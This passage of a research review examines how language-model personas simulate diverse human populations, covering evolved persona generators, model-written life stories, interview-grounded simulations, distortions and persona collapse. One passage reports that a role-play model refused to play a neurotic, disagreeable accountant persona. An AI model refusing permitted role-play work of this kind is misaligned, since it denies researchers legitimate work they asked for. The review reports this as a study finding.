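AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, then has a language model edit the program, scores the new versions and keeps the best for further editing. After 500 rounds, Paglieri and colleagues tested the best program on ten new questionnaires. It scored 0.82 for coverage, compared with 0.73 for personas drawn at random from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas and 0.65 for a program that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had designed to maximise diversity. The comparison with NVIDIA's personas is a little unfair because they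 describe present-day Americans. The questionnaires covered groups such as Viking warriors and Mongolian nomads, and only the evolved program could tailor its personas to them.

Broader coverage did not make the personas much less realistic in these tests. Three language models judged between 93.0% and 99.2% of 1,000 personas to be realistic. Language models are questionable judges of this, but Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 personas with 1,000 people who had taken a Big Five personality test. Of those personas, 98% fell within the range of the human results. They covered 62.9% of that range, compared with 51.5% for NVIDIA's personas, and also came closer to the real frequencies.

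The improvement in frequencies is surprising because the method doesn't take them into account. Paglieri and colleagues' explanation is that the other methods produce too many agreeable people. In a simulated car crash, personas from those methods stayed polite and cooperative even towards a distracted driver who had badly damaged their car, while some of the evolved personas lost their tempers. If the original personas are this similar, making them more varied also makes them more realistic.

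Accounting for how attributes depend on one another may not increase diversity when a population is already varied. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025) compared two ways of generating people with attributes such as car ownership and driving licences. The method that took more account of these dependencies produced more feasible people (95.3% against 90.8%) but scored lower for diversity (76.0% against 80.3%).

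Paglieri and colleagues argue that a developer who has covered every view can later resample the personas to match any population. This would make coverage the best first step whatever the final target. But the developer still needs data on how common each view is, and resampling can't restore a view that is missing. Even the best program left more than a third of the human range uncovered, and that result comes from a personality test, not from moral questions. The two or three dimensions, which a language model chose, are also few for describing a moral outlook.

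### Who may set the weights

Conitzer and colleagues start from the stakeholders, meaning everyone an AI system will affect. If developers can't consult them all, they could select a representative group, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives. Conitzer and colleagues also propose a form of simulation in which a model learns to predict how different evaluators would rate a response, and developers apply it to a large sample of profiles that matches the stakeholder population. This sets proportions by population share, but the population is the people affected, who may live in many countries.

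Democratic voting rules usually satisfy anonymity, which means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Everyone's vote therefore counts equally, and uncorrected oversampling violates this. Conitzer and colleagues think unequal weights may sometimes be justified in AI development, for example if some evaluators have more experience or if some have influenced others. Protecting a small group is a different justification, and its strength depends on how the data is used. Four hundred examples from a small group have little effect on other users if the model draws on them only when a user asks for that viewpoint, but the majority can reasonably object if the examples change the default answer for everyone.

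With a fair sample, a developer still has to decide how to combine its members' judgments. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three standard voting rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots. A developer who uses personas to choose a single best response for each prompt is relying on such a rule, knowingly or not, and discards every other view. The developer can better preserve minority views by keeping the answers separate, picking among them by lottery or using a rule that selects several. Picking by lottery corresponds to distributional pluralism, and selecting several answers corresponds to Overton pluralism.

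Developers could also build separate models for groups that disagree deeply. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this can divide people unnecessarily and that some institutions, such as a national government, may need one system for everyone.

In practice, the developer usually decides whom to simulate and in what proportions. Greco and colleagues describe NVIDIA's data-generation software, which follows whatever distributions its user specifies, so a choice about whose views count may be a few lines in a configuration file. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that alignment requires fair principles for including the different values people hold. At a minimum, other people need to know the proportions before they can dispute them. Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist on which researchers would state their target population and the attributes they used.

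### Views the developer considers harmful

Any real population includes people whose views a developer would not want a model to promote, and leaving them out makes the simulated population less accurate. Anthis and colleagues point out that a faithful simulation of prejudiced people has to include their prejudices, even false ones. A model also needs some knowledge of hateful views to recognise them, and Sorensen and colleagues list hate speech detection among the uses of models that can take up different perspectives.

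Distributional pluralism, however, would pass these views on to users. Sorensen and colleagues therefore let developers set safety limits on which answers count as reasonable, and suggest that some viewpoints, such as hate speech, should perhaps be unavailable even on request. They acknowledge that any such limits will be somewhat subjective or arbitrary.

Minority outlooks risk being left out because they often look harmful to the majority. A persona who believes that only men should be priests belongs in a sample of religious opinion, whatever the developer thinks of the belief, because large churches teach it. A persona who wants to drive an ethnic group out of the country is a different case. A developer could use its statements to train a hate speech detector, or have a model describe the position and the objections to it, without training an assistant to argue for expulsion.

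Excluding particular answers is usually better than excluding whole people. Someone with hateful views on immigration may have ordinary views on caring for ageing parents. If ten of 100 personas hold a minority outlook and the developer removes four of them for their answers to one question, that outlook's share falls to about 6% on every other question.

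## Labels, life stories, surveys and interviews as descriptions of a person

A developer who has chosen the people to simulate still has to describe each one to the model. Labels would describe the mechanic from the invented example as 64, white, conservative and Mennonite. A life story might add that his grandmother lived in the back bedroom when he was a boy. His survey answers could show that he thinks adult children should take in their parents but also supports public funding for nursing homes. In an interview he might explain that his sister did most of the work when their father was ill, and that he still feels guilty about it. The model has to fill in whatever the description leaves out, often from what it has learned about conservatives or Mennonites in general.

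Only real people can supply survey answers and interviews, which takes time and money. A language model can write life stories by the thousand.

### Life stories written by a model

Anthology, the method introduced in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, produces and selects life stories in four steps:

1. A base model receives a request such as "Tell me about yourself" and continues it with a first-person life story. The request is deliberately plain, because academic wording tends to produce highly educated narrators.
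2. The model answers demographic questions as the narrator, several times each. If it says "over 65" in seven answers out of ten, the story gets a 70% probability of having a narrator over 65.
3. A program compares these probabilities with the details of real survey respondents. It multiplies the probabilities of a respondent's traits, so a story with a 70% chance of a narrator over 65 and a 50% chance of a female one scores 0.35 for a woman of 70.
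4. The program adds the respondent's actual demographic details to the best-matching story, and the model answers the survey with this text in its input.

The narrator of one life story, now in their sixties, grew up poor in the countryside and sometimes had a big bowl of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk for breakfast. Their mother spent the child's allowance on red roses, and the child would have preferred bread and milk but didn't dare protest. A list of labels would record only an age, a region and an income. But even the story doesn't show what the narrator thinks about most political questions.

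The paper tested Anthology on three Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. It reports gains of up to 18% in matching the distribution of real answers and 27% in consistency, which is how closely the correlations between answers resemble those among real people. These figures correspond to the paper's comparison between careful and random matching of stories to respondents, so they don't show how much better life stories are than labels.

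Life stories reduced the distance between simulated and real answers by at most about 10% on a whole survey, compared with the better of two kinds of label. The distance measures how far the simulated answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real distribution. On the political survey with Meta's Llama 3 70B, it was 0.348 for labels and 0.313 for life stories, while two random halves of the real respondents differed by only 0.091. With Mixtral 8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral, a short biography made from labels did better than freely written life stories on two of the three surveys.

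*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) turned the method into an open-source website with 35,000 life stories. To make the stories longer and more varied, the researchers had a base model answer interview questions from the American Voices Project, a large study of Americans' lives. On the same three Pew surveys, with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the distance from real answers was 23% to 37% lower with these stories than with the better kind of label. The gain is much larger than Anthology's, but the tests cover only 20 questions and use a different model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new stories. Yu and colleagues say that their system doesn't replace studies with human participants.

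The life stories in both collections are invented. A model writes each story, guesses the narrator's demographics and then answers as the narrator. If its training text about a small church came mainly from outsiders, its stories about members may repeat the outsiders' view. Researchers also have no real person to compare with each story, so they can check only whether the answers have the right proportions overall.

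### Interviews with real people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated real people and compared each simulation with the person it represented. They collected the data in 2024, and the study's 2026 revision uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the participants.

The 1,052 participants were US adults, recruited online to resemble the population in age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each spoke for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which asked 99 questions adapted from the American Voices Project and an average of 82 follow-up questions. Participants spoke an average of 6,491 words each. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion, took a personality test, played five games for money and took part in five psychology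 experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Park and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 one of five descriptions of each participant and had it predict that person's answers. One description listed the participant's ideology, party, race, gender and age. Another was a short paragraph the participant had written about themselves. The other three were the participant's remaining survey answers, the interview transcript, and both together. They always withheld the answer to be predicted. They also excluded 27 survey questions that the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words, which left 150.

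| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Demographic labels | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Labels were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, even though they included party and ideology. A set of personas that all gave the most common answer would score 59.3% but contain no minority views. The self-written paragraphs were no better. In one, a 20-year-old New Yorker mentions sport, travel, restaurants and a close family. These details would help a model write in a convincing voice but reveal little about the writer's views on abortion or prisons.

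A better description raised scores more than a better model did. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 56.2% with labels and 68.3% with the combined description. Opus 5.5 scored about four points higher with each description, while replacing labels with the combined description added about twelve points with either model. The comparison is slightly uneven because GPT-4o also received notes on each person and instructions to reason step by step.

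### Why people's own consistency matters

Participants changed their answers to about one question in five over the two weeks. Some may have changed their minds, but others probably misread a question or had no firm view. If a simulated person answers such a question differently from the original, the mismatch may not come from a flaw in the description. Test-retest consistency, the rate at which people repeat their own answers, is therefore a fairer standard than 100% agreement. By this standard, the combined description closed about 65% of the gap between the accuracy of labels and the participants' own consistency.

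However, test-retest consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a simulation's accuracy. Suppose someone would choose "agree" nine times out of ten and "disagree" the other time. Their answers on two occasions would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicted "agree" would be right 90% of the time. A simulation could therefore score higher than a person's own consistency without having better information about the person than they have themselves.

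Researchers sometimes divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers, which makes weak methods look stronger. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would score about 75% on this measure. Park and colleagues had planned to use the measure as a main result, but they put raw accuracy first in their revision.

### What an interview says about someone's values

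The interviews contained explicit answers to about 10% of each person's survey questions, according to labels that Opus 5.5 assigned for 200 participants. Including answers that it could reasonably infer raised the figure to 41%. The transcripts contained or implied the answer to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of questions on social and moral attitudes, where just 1% of answers were explicit.

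The interview script allows over ten minutes for the participant's life story, about five for their political views and just over one for what they value most in life. It includes no moral dilemmas. Interviews better predicted answers about background, work, religion and well-being, while other survey answers better predicted attitudes. For a developer trying to preserve moral outlooks, a good set of questions about values may therefore be more useful than another hour of questions about people's lives.

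The model's inferences also varied in quality. One participant said they had been on disability benefits for about 17 years, so the model could safely infer that they had no supervisor at work. Another called themselves very liberal on almost everything, and Opus 5.5 treated this as evidence of their view on the death penalty. That guess would often be right, but not for a liberal who supports the death penalty, and simulations can easily leave out people with such mixed views.

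Much shorter interviews worked nearly as well. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so most of the benefit came from what people said rather than how they said it. A developer who also wants to reproduce someone's way of arguing might still need the full transcript, because the multiple-choice survey used to measure accuracy doesn't test that.

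### Eight ways in which simulated populations differ from real ones

A simulation can predict individual answers fairly well and still misrepresent the population. Park and colleagues therefore measured eight distortions that earlier researchers had found. The table compares personas built from labels with those built from interviews and survey answers.

| Distortion | Measure | Labels | Interview and survey | Real people | Gap closed |
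|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Compressed variation | Spread of answers relative to real people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong distribution | Distance between the simulated and real answers | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-correlated answers | Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
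| Collapse onto one dimension | Share of variation that a single underlying factor explains | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects | Size relative to the effect on real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality | Score for favouring the choice that earns the most money | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

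The median distortion shrank by 53.5%. Seven of the eight distortions fell by roughly half or a little more, but none disappeared, and the eighth, hyper-rationality, didn't improve at all.

The remaining loss of variation could greatly reduce the number of simulated people with rare views. If opinions followed a bell curve, about 23 people in 1,000 would be more than two standard deviations to one side of the average. In a simulated population with 87% of the real spread, about 11 would be that far out, and with 70%, only two. This is a rough guide, because survey answers don't follow a neat bell curve.

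The over-correlation, the collapse onto one dimension and the ideological sorting all make personas too predictable. Real conservatives and liberals hold some of each other's views. Personas built from labels do this much less, and even those built from interviews and survey answers do it less than real people.

Training the simulator can reduce the distortions further. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model from Alibaba, on the descriptions and answers of some participants and tested it on others. With interviews and surveys, it predicted 75.2% of answers correctly and closed a median of 69.3% of the distortion gaps. With labels alone, it reached 62.2% and closed only 28%, so the trained model still needed a good description. Training also required real people's answers to the questions the model would later predict, which a developer generating data on new questions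 wouldn't have.

### Stereotypes and differences between groups

Park and colleagues also checked whether simulated people resembled the individuals or a generic respondent. They had Opus 5.5 answer the survey with no information about anyone, and compared its answers with those given by personas of 200 participants. Personas built from labels agreed with this generic respondent on 75% of questions and with the actual person on 61%. Personas built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic respondent on 64% and with the person on 73%.

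A related test measured stereotyping by comparing each persona's answers with the person's own answers and with those Opus 5.5 predicted from the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party alone. Personas built from the self-written paragraphs agreed with the demographic prediction more often than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points. Personas built from interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person, by 3.6 points. That is an important change, but the margin is small considering how much information the model had about each participant. The test also covers only the answers people chose, not their reasons.

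Better descriptions made accuracy more equal across some groups. With labels, the model was 7.9 points more accurate for the best-predicted ideological group than for the worst. Interviews and survey answers together reduced this gap to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in participants' own consistency. With interviews alone it was 6.9 points, which wasn't a clear improvement, and with the self-written paragraphs it was largest, at 10.3. Differences by education and income also shrank with the combined description, and differences by gender were always below one point.

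Race was an exception, with the accuracy gap between racial groups growing from 1.8 points with labels to 2.9 with the combined description and 3.6 with interviews alone. Accuracy still rose considerably for every racial group, and the consistency of participants' own answers varied by race about as much. The gap by religious attendance also grew, from 2.7 to 3.9 points. This increase is small but unwelcome for anyone using the method to preserve religious outlooks.

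These comparisons are too broad to show how well the method works for small minorities. The survey question on race, for example, divides people only into white, black and other.

### Choices that cost money

Richer descriptions didn't help predict how people behaved in the games. In one, the dictator game, a player divides $5 between themselves and a stranger. In another, the public goods game, four players each receive $4 and decide how much to put into a common fund, which the organisers double and share equally. Players get back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so the selfish choice is to give nothing, although everyone would earn more if they all gave everything than if nobody gave anything.

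The average prediction error was 0.27 with labels and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A perfect prediction scores zero, and random guessing scores 0.39. Predicting the average choice for everyone scored 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The personas also tended too much towards the choice that earned the most money.

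A likely reason is that the descriptions contained almost nothing relevant to the choice. Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring a participant's choice in only 5.5% of cases. People may also describe themselves as generous and still keep the $5. Training on real choices didn't solve the problem. The trained model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone and overestimated their willingness to contribute.

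This matters less if a developer wants a model to express people's stated values than if the model has to predict what they will do. But a moral outlook includes how people act. Persona-based data might correctly record that members of a religious community believe in giving to strangers but misstate how much they give.

### Open-ended answers, other countries and cost

The General Social Survey asks people to pick an answer, whereas training data usually consists of written replies. In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) tested written replies using interviews with public figures. They had GPT-4.1 answer questions as 100 of these people and compared its replies with what the people had said in later interviews.

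Given only the person's name, the model produced replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.21 out of 5 for similarity of content. Adding a Wikipedia profile made no real difference (2.17), but adding 1,000 questions and answers from earlier interviews raised the score to 2.62. The interviews also reduced the share of replies that contradicted known facts about the person from 19.9% to 12.4%. A score of 3 means moderate overlap, so the replies still missed much of what people had said. Other judges gave quite different scores, but Li and colleagues found that each of them rated the best interview-based methods above the name alone. Famous people are a special case, because the model's training data probably included text about them.

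Park and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States and did their interviews in English. Only 2.3% of them hadn't finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. There is some evidence from other countries, at least for surveys. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, using either seven labels or about 175 survey answers per person. With labels, the simulated opinions were too close to the average, and there were too few wrong answers and "don't know" replies to finance questions. The longer descriptions reduced both problems but didn't remove them.

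The questions concerned retirement and money, so the study doesn't show whether the same would hold for moral views. It also isn't fully independent, since two of its authors worked on Park and colleagues' study. Several members of Park and colleagues' team have stakes in companies that sell simulations of people. They designed their study and collected the data before founding those companies, but revised the study afterwards. They registered the comparison of interviews with labels in advance, but not the tests of survey answers or the measures of distortion.

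Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. At that rate, paying 400 members of a small community would cost $24,000, before recruitment. A large AI company could easily afford this, and shorter interviews might cost less. Finding 400 willing people may be harder, especially in a community that distrusts technology companies. Developers would also need consent from their own participants, because the people Park and colleagues interviewed agreed only to academic use.

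## Which model plays the personas, and how varied the simulated population is

Two models given the same description can produce very different personas. A base model would continue an interview with the mechanic as a transcript, while a post-trained model would follow an instruction to answer as him. Studies of simulated opinion disagree partly because they used different kinds of model and set them different tasks.

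*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emulation from estimation. In emulation, the model answers as one person many times, and researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model directly states what percentage of a population would choose each option. Persona-based data depends on emulation, because the developer needs the replies themselves.

### Answering as people and estimating percentages

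Grief-Albert and colleagues used 59 questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality, each with four possible answers. They tested the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and of two sizes of Ai2's Olmo 3. The models simulated Americans in general and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

For emulation, each base model continued an interview in which the participant had already said, for example, that they were a Democrat. Each post-trained model received an instruction to answer as a person with that attribute. The models wrote 100 free replies to every question, and another language model sorted the replies into the four options. The researchers then compared the simulated and real shares:

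distance = ½ × the sum, over all options, of |real share − simulated share|

Suppose real people split 40, 30, 20 and 10% across four options. A simulation that splits 60, 30, 10 and 0% has a distance of 0.20 from the real split, because a fifth of its answers would have to move to other options to match it. It also leaves out the smallest view entirely. A simulation that gives every option 25% has the same distance, but it raises the smallest view's share from 10% to 25%.

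| Model | Distance when answering as people | Distance when stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.271 | 0.271 |

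The base models were clearly better at emulation. The post-trained models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies, measured by shared word pairs. This happened despite a high sampling temperature, which gives unlikely words a better chance.

The base models also came closer to the real differences between groups. Their simulated groups differed about 70% as much as the real groups did, while those of the post-trained models differed 2 to 2.2 times as much. The base models also better reproduced which groups were close together and which were far apart.

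However, post-trained models are easy to beat. The base models beat an equal split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On a second measure, which penalises an answer more the further it falls from the right place on the scale, they beat it in 20 of 21, so many of their errors were near misses. Between 13% and 21% of their replies were unusable. The two kinds of model also received different prompts, which may explain some of the gap. Developers of the most capable models don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't check whether those versions perform similarly.

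The post-trained versions of the two larger models did better at estimation than their base versions, and the two 7B versions did about equally well. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar contrast within a single post-trained model. On 100 opinion questions, the distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of real Americans was 0.46 when it answered as 100 personas and 0.22 when it stated the percentages. Matching the personas to the respondents' demographics didn't help.

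A developer could combine the two tasks by asking a post-trained model for the percentages, assigning stances to the personas in those proportions, and then having the model write the replies. This would control how many personas take each stance, but not whether their reasons are realistic. The percentages would also need checking, because even Claude Opus 4.6 put about 14 answers in 100 under the wrong option, an error large enough to hide a view held by one person in ten.

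### Why post-trained models give narrower answers

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model may be playing a helpful assistant who is, in turn, playing the persona. When asked to answer as a Republican, it may give the assistant's impression of a Republican, and its impressions of other people would all share the assistant's traits. This would also explain why such models are better at estimation, since a helpful assistant asked for percentages tries to get them right.

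They also give a simpler explanation, that post-training makes a model's output less varied whatever the task. Jang and colleagues provide good evidence for this, because they found the same narrowing in tasks that involve no simulated person. When they asked GPT-4o to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. Its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. Five other families of post-trained models were also biased towards particular numbers of their own.

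They then measured the problem at each stage of training for OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, by asking for answers in stated proportions. The average distance from those proportions rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Further training does not always make the problem worse. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on ordinary text and code did slightly better than the original base model, while the version trained to follow instructions did much worse.

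Narrowing alone can exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. If a model always gives each group's most common answer, every simulated Democrat will support the policy and every simulated Republican will oppose it, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes 100. The twofold exaggeration therefore doesn't require an assistant that stereotypes Republicans. But the assistant explanation remains possible, because a model that picks a number or flips a coin for a user is still answering as the assistant.

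Different personas giving the same answer matters more than one persona repeating itself. In Jang and colleagues' test, 57% of persona-question pairs produced an identical answer 50 times in a row. Real people are fairly consistent too. Park and colleagues' participants repeated about four in five of their answers after two weeks. A population of personas with fixed opinions could still be diverse if those opinions differed in the right proportions.

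Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured the differences between personas more directly. She gave models descriptions of about 60 words based on real respondents to the World Values Survey in 12 countries, including their attitudes to tradition, trust in others and religion. Each persona answered once, with the option the model rated most likely. She then divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means the simulated answers varied as much as the real ones.

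For Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio fell from 1.22 in the base version to 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and reinforcement learning then changed it very little. The share of respondents whose answer the model predicted correctly rose by less than a percentage point. In OLMo 2, by contrast, every stage lowered the ratio.

A ratio of 1.22 also means that the base model's answers were more spread out than people's. It correctly predicted 50.3% of individual people's answers, slightly fewer than the 52.6% it would have got by giving every persona the most common answer to each question. Even so, its overall proportions were closer to the real ones than those of any other model in the study. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also warns against relying on the variety of base models. In its experiments, base models gave many more invalid answers than instruction-tuned models, and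 their valid answers were less stable. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied less than people's.

A base model is therefore a reasonable choice for producing varied replies, as Anthology concluded, but the developer has to discard unusable replies and check that the differences between the rest reflect the personas. A base model would also do poorly at the critiques and rewrites for which PERSONA used GPT-4.

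### Measuring persona collapse

A simulated population can give a wide range of answers and still consist of only a few types of people. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this persona collapse. They wrote 1,144 personas by combining 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics, occupation, hobbies and personality. Each persona took a 44-question personality test, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced itself three times. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, covered ten models, and the later revision covers eight. None are base models.

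On the personality test, each person's 44 answers become a point in 44-dimensional space. Xiao and colleagues compared the simulated people's points with those of 2,058 real people in three ways.

**Coverage** is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby. "Nearby" means no further away than the person's fifth-nearest real neighbour:

coverage = (real people with at least one persona nearby) ÷ (all real people)

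**Uniformity** shows whether the personas form clumps. The researchers scatter random points through the space and add up the distances from these points to the nearest persona, which gives U. They also add up the distances from a sample of personas to their own nearest neighbours, which gives W. The result is the Hopkins statistic:

H = U ÷ (U + W)

If the personas are scattered at random, U and W are similar and H is about 0.5. If they form tight clumps, each persona is close to its nearest neighbour while many random points land in the gaps between clumps, so H approaches 1.

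**Complexity** estimates how many independent ways people differ from those around them. For a persona whose nearest neighbours are at distances r₁ to rₖ, with rₖ the furthest, it is

LID = −1 ÷ (the average of log(rᵢ ÷ rₖ))

LID stands for local intrinsic dimensionality. If people differ only along a line, such as from left to right, their neighbours are spread evenly over a range of distances and LID is about 1. If they differ in many ways, most neighbours are almost as far away as the furthest one. The ratios of their distances to the furthest distance are then close to 1, the logarithms of those ratios are close to zero, and LID is high. Two thousand personas spaced evenly along a line could have good coverage and uniformity but would vary in only one way.

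| Population | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity (LID) | Fidelity to assigned traits | Gap between "high" and "low" personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

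The small Qwen3-4B reached 80% of the human range, but its personas had only half the complexity of real people. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model from a Chinese company, had the most complex population and the best uniformity, but its personas resembled almost none of the real people. Adding more personas did not help, presumably because the new ones were similar to the old ones.

Even a perfect simulator would leave some mismatch, because the personas combined attributes freely, included people from countries such as Nigeria and Brazil, and were not matched to the 2,058 real people. This affects coverage more than complexity.

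Fidelity is the correlation between the personality traits a persona was given and those it showed on the test. The most faithful models also produced the most extreme populations. The last column of the table gives the difference between personas with a high and a low level of a trait, such as extroverts and introverts, in units of the standard deviation within those groups. Personality researchers consider a difference of 2 very large, and at that size two bell curves overlap by about a third. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a difference of more than 6, at which the overlap is below 0.3%.

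A developer who chose a model by how reliably it follows persona descriptions could therefore end up with the most caricatured population. The easiest way for a model to rank personas correctly is to give everyone described as extroverted the top answers and everyone described as introverted the bottom ones. The profiles may also contribute to the problem, since they sorted people into categories such as "high" and "low" and had no category for the moderately sociable.

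Some models also refused to play unusual personas. HER-32B, another role-play model, refused to introduce itself as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant, partly on the grounds that such a temperament didn't suit a stable accounting career. Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept profiles like this because such accountants exist.

### Training a model to play characters

Xiao and colleagues compared two role-play models from the CoSER project, which had been fine-tuned on literary characters, with general-purpose models of the same families and sizes. The role-play models covered less of the human personality range. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 for the Llama pair and from 0.64 to 0.38 for the Qwen pair, although the paper's first version gave the second figure as 0.56. The Llama-based CoSER model chose the midpoint of the scale for 83.7% of its personality answers. The gap between "high"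 and "low" personas also shrank in both pairs, but it remained much larger than among real people.

The moral dilemmas gave the opposite result. Xiao and colleagues calculated how much of the five-point answer scale each population used:

effective number of answers = 1 ÷ (the sum of the squared shares of the five answers)

This measure equals 5 if all the answers are equally common and 1 if everyone gives the same answer. It rose from 2.99 to 4.27 for the Llama pair and from 1.83 to 1.95 for the Qwen pair. So in these two comparisons, role-play training narrowed the simulated population's range of personalities but not its range of moral answers.

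The wider range is only useful if it reflects the personas, since a model that answered at random would score close to 5. On the personality test, MiniMax-M2-Her used more of the scale than real people did (4.49 against 3.69) but covered only 6% of those people. The moral dilemmas have no human answers for comparison, but other results suggest that much of the increase for the Llama pair is noise.

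If the new answers came from the personas' values, a persona's attributes should help to predict its answers. Political outlook explained about 0.4% of the variation in the ordinary Llama model's moral answers and 0.3% in the CoSER version's. With 1,144 personas in four political groups, a trait with no influence would be expected to explain about 0.26% (3 ÷ 1,143) by chance. Gender, country and social class explained hardly anything either. The answers could still depend on other attributes, such as religion.

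The self-introductions allow a more direct check, because each persona wrote three. Xiao and colleagues measured features such as length, vocabulary and hedging, and calculated how much of the variation came from differences between personas and how much from differences between one persona's own attempts. Differences between personas accounted for less of the variation in the role-play models, at 28% against 33% for the Llama pair and 23% against 34% for the Qwen pair. These features concern style, so they can't show what happened with the moral answers. Testing that would require giving each persona the same dilemmas several times.

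Noise is a serious flaw in training data because it undermines steerability. If a devout persona and a secular one both give scattered answers, a model trained on them learns to largely ignore the description of the person.

In another setting, Jang and colleagues made GPT-4o's answers more varied by changing the prompts, then checked whether the extra variation followed real divisions. The simulated gaps between Democrats and Republicans, which random noise would have blurred, moved closer to the real ones, with the correlation across questions rising from 0.57 to 0.68.

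Training a model on real people's survey answers can make it more accurate but narrow the range of its answers. Ziaei trained a model on answers to some World Values Survey questions and tested it on six others. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread of answers fell from 64% of the human level to 50%. Sampling at a higher temperature barely changed this. In another experiment, she gave a smaller model larger rewards for answers that were more common among real people in the same country, and the spread fell from 70% to 21%. The most common answer always earned the largest reward, so the model learned to give it, as in the coffee and tea example.

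*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports the opposite. Fine-tuning on human answers raised the average variance of simulated answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 among real respondents. But the distributions of simulated and real answers still differed detectably on nearly all of the 22 main questions. Training on survey data can evidently make a simulated population more or less varied, and getting the overall variation about right doesn't ensure that each view has the right share.

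### Why political differences can double or disappear

In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups, most of them political. Yet in the eight models in Xiao and colleagues' revised paper, political outlook explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral answers. It explained 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for MiniMax-M2, which appear only in the paper's first version.

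The questions about economic inequality covered a subject on which American parties disagree sharply, while the dilemmas were personal disputes in which the persona had to decide whether the narrator or the others involved were in the wrong. Real liberals and conservatives may largely agree about these disputes, and without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether 0.5% is too low.

The prompts also differed. Grief-Albert and colleagues described a Republican only by political affiliation, whereas Xiao and colleagues included it as one of 26 attributes. The moral prompt also told the persona to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer", which may have made the models more likely to disregard the person's politics.

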